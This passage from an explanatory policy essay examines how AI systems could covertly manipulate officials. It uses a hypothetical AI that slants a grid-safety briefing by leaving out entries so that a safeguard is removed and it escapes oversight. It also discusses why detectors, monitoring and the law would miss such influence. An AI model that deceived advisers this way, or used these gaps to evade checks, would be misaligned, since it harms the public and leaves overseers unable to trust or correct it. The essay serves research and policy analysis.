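Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and incentive to use, and DISARM's interface read that plan, so it didn't have to detect the manipulation. A ministry would have no such plan to read. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was at most 0.11, so they abandoned that approach.

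Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how often a detector would wrongly flag an honest adviser or how much good advice people would reject as a result. It also can't show which part of the interface helped, and the first notice alone may account for much of the benefit. It didn't test whether people start to ignore the warnings after a few weeks.

The tags would help little with the list of dark nights, because they point to words on the screen and the briefing misleads by leaving entries out. The conversation with the AI also takes place in the spokesman's office, so only he would see any tags. They might still help the minister indirectly if they kept him from being sincerely persuaded himself.

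Smith and colleagues warn that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system. They suggest that the interface should sometimes tell users to leave the conversation or ask a human. They also want the AI itself to change when a user objects, for example by presenting competing views, so that users don't have to defend themselves repeatedly.

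### What developers can measure

Developers could reduce the problem earlier by testing models before release. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of manipulative tactics a model uses (its "propensity") doesn't reliably predict how far it changes people's minds (its "efficacy"), so developers need to measure both.

Suppose model A flatters or frightens people in 30% of its replies and moves their opinions by 2 points, while model B uses these tactics in 1% of its replies and moves opinions by 10 points. A developer who counted only tactics would worry about A and release B. One who measured only the change in opinion would do the opposite, even though A often tries to manipulate people and might succeed with someone more vulnerable than the volunteers.

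Automated tests are cheaper than experiments with people, but they can't accurately measure how well an AI manipulates people. Akbulut and colleagues argue that whether manipulation succeeds depends on both parties, so a test needs a human whose mind can change. Some developers use a second model to play the human, but the result is then only as realistic as the imitation. Experiments with people can't ethically cause serious harm, so Akbulut and colleagues look for small harms, which might matter if they affected millions of people.

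Even together, the two measures can miss a case like the grid briefing. Model B might have moved people by 10 points by giving them excellent reasons, or by giving them only the facts on one side. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of efficacy includes the effects of honest persuasion. To tell the two apart, a developer could run the same test on invented cases, some in which the safeguard is useful and others in which it is useless. If people who talked to the model ended up equally keen to drop the safeguard in both kinds of case, the model would be moving them regardless of the facts.

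### How three developers treat manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches such a level when it could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. For manipulation, this means the model could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, making harm on a severe scale more likely. Google DeepMind (2026) links the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues to this level.

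Google DeepMind still calls the level exploratory in the April 2026 version of the framework. The framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person exploits the model to harm others. An AI with its own aim would fall under a different part, which covers models that can understand their situation and get around basic oversight. The grid case could involve both, since an AI trying to get the rule removed might use manipulation to escape oversight.

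The definition also refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model". The minister never interacts with the model, so a test based on this wording might measure the AI's effect on the spokesman and miss its effect on her.

Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security against theft of such models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning is plausible for a flood of false stories, which journalists can expose, but less so for a private briefing in which every entry is true. The company also considers its existing controls, such as background checks, sufficient against misuse by its own staff, but they may not be enough if the insider is the chief executive, as in the loyal AI scenario.

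An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement overall but criticises the governance section as thin. It says the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, included persuasion. The company's updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three areas, none of them persuasion. OpenAI explained that its rules already prohibit using its products to manipulate political views, and that it would continue to study persuasion and investigate misuse. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had disappeared even from the list of risks for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for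 society and regulators, or for its rules on how people may use its models.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, meaning risks of severe and widespread harm. OpenAI describes tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for the other three risks but not for manipulation, for which it says that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

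Monitoring suits the examples OpenAI gives, which include influence operations and election interference, because such campaigns often use many accounts that behave alike. A spokesman who asks for a briefing every Monday looks like any other customer, so monitoring would probably miss him. It also can't undo a decision the minister has already made.

Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its voluntary safety policy. According to its *Voluntary Commitments*, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which serves as its compliance document for California's AI safety law. The framework covers harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and includes a tiered system for evaluating models. The older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where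 the law requires less.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic include manipulation in the documents they write for regulators. This suggests the law has helped keep it on the companies' lists, though it doesn't show that they test for it thoroughly.

### What the law reaches

#### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, the ban on harmful manipulation described earlier, also covers harm to people other than the one whose behaviour changes. It could therefore in principle apply to a briefing that leads a minister to make a decision that endangers hospital patients. A regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely and that the briefing appreciably impaired the minister's ability to make an informed decision. The second is hard to prove when every entry in the briefing is true.

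Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI. The minister deals with the spokesman, so this duty doesn't help her. Organisations must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This duty doesn't cover a private briefing, because it isn't published. If the spokesman checks every entry and then gives the same text to the press, the exception would probably apply, although his check can't reveal what the AI left out.

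The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which would probably include an AI responsible for the safety of an electricity supply. Its overseers must be able to override it and must be aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. These requirements protect the engineer who operates the system more than the minister who decides whether that engineer is needed. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Before the amendments passed, AlgorithmWatch warned that they might also relieve organisations of their duty to make sure staff understand AI.

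Developers of the most powerful models can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), companies that sign it must always treat harmful manipulation and loss of control as systemic risks, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. They must describe how each risk could arise, and their testing should include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. But the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* states that companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

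The code binds the company that built the underlying model. It does not cover a grid company that buys the model and tells it to argue against a safety rule, although Article 5 would still apply.

#### Chatbots in campaigns

Election law often regulates the payment for a message rather than the message. Lin's *Governing AI Persuasion* shows how this leaves a gap in Canada. Canadian law requires political advertisements to name whoever authorised them, but online content generally counts as advertising only if someone pays to place it, or normally would. A party can therefore run a persuasive chatbot on its own website without saying who authorised it, although it must still report the cost as an election expense. Even the rules on paid advertisements don't apply between elections.

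Lin, who also worked on the voter experiments described earlier, proposes that a chatbot campaigning for a party should state year-round that it is an AI and who sponsors it. During campaigns, the sponsor would also have to keep a record of what the chatbot may promote, which claims it must not make and when it should pass a conversation to a person. Election officials could ask to see this record. Keeping such a record is more practical than archiving every conversation, since each voter gets different answers, but it wouldn't reveal a slant that came from the model's training.

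In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for misleading information that its website chatbot had given a customer. Lin points out that the customer lost a specific sum of money, whereas harm to an election is spread over many people and nearly impossible to measure.

Most of these proposals would not cover the grid company, because its chatbot could tell customers every day that the sign-off rule causes power cuts without mentioning a party or a candidate.

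#### Lobbyists and foreign agents

Lobbying registers record people and organisations, so an AI can appear in them only through the human or company it works for. They also differ in which people they cover. Britain's register of consultant lobbyists covers people who lobby ministers for clients, but not a company's own staff, so the grid company's spokesman wouldn't be on it.

Under America's Foreign Agents Registration Act, many people who do political work at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, company or individual must register. An AI with its own aim is none of these. If a foreign government had secretly trained the AI, that government would be a foreign principal under the law, but a spokesman who didn't know about it would have no reason to register. A register could reveal more if lobbyists had to state which AI systems drafted their material, who supplies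 those systems and who can change their instructions. An honest lobbyist could provide the first two details but might not know who can change the instructions.

### What the safeguards cost

Every safeguard takes time. If the rule really is useless and leaves homes dark on 11 nights each winter, a minister who spends one more winter gathering evidence causes 11 avoidable dark nights. AlgorithmWatch expects busy officials to object to the extra work, and replies that some friction is an essential part of democracy. That seems right for decisions about safeguards, but few people would want the same procedure for scheduling routine maintenance. The minister could reserve the full set of checks for decisions that are hard to reverse or that remove somebody's power to stop the AI.

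Strict standards also reject good proposals. Requiring seven successes in ten trials passes only 2% of unsafe systems, but it rejects 44% of safe ones. Lowering the pass mark to six would reject 21% of safe systems and pass 8% of unsafe ones. The minister should weigh these two errors by how much harm each would do.

Innocent people may also come under suspicion. Suppose 10 of 1,000 briefings are manipulative, and a detector catches eight of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag about 50 honest briefings, or about six for every manipulative one it caught. An accusation could end a spokesman's career, and even a spokesman who delivered a slanted briefing may have believed every word of it. A flag should therefore lead to a request for the missing records before anyone accuses him.

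A minister who learns that she was covertly influenced may also come to distrust advisers who have done nothing wrong. In the DISARM experiment, participants' trust in AI assistants generally fell after they learned what the chatbot had been doing, whether or not they had seen the warnings. Such caution may be healthy, but it doesn't help the minister tell a good briefing from a bad one. If she discounts all briefings equally, an honest warning loses as much influence as a slanted list.

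A manipulator could exploit this. The company could discredit an engineer who had kept a careful record of refused changes just by suggesting that a chatbot wrote the record. If the minister no longer knew which documents to believe, she might ask the spokesman, whom she had trusted for years, what he thought.
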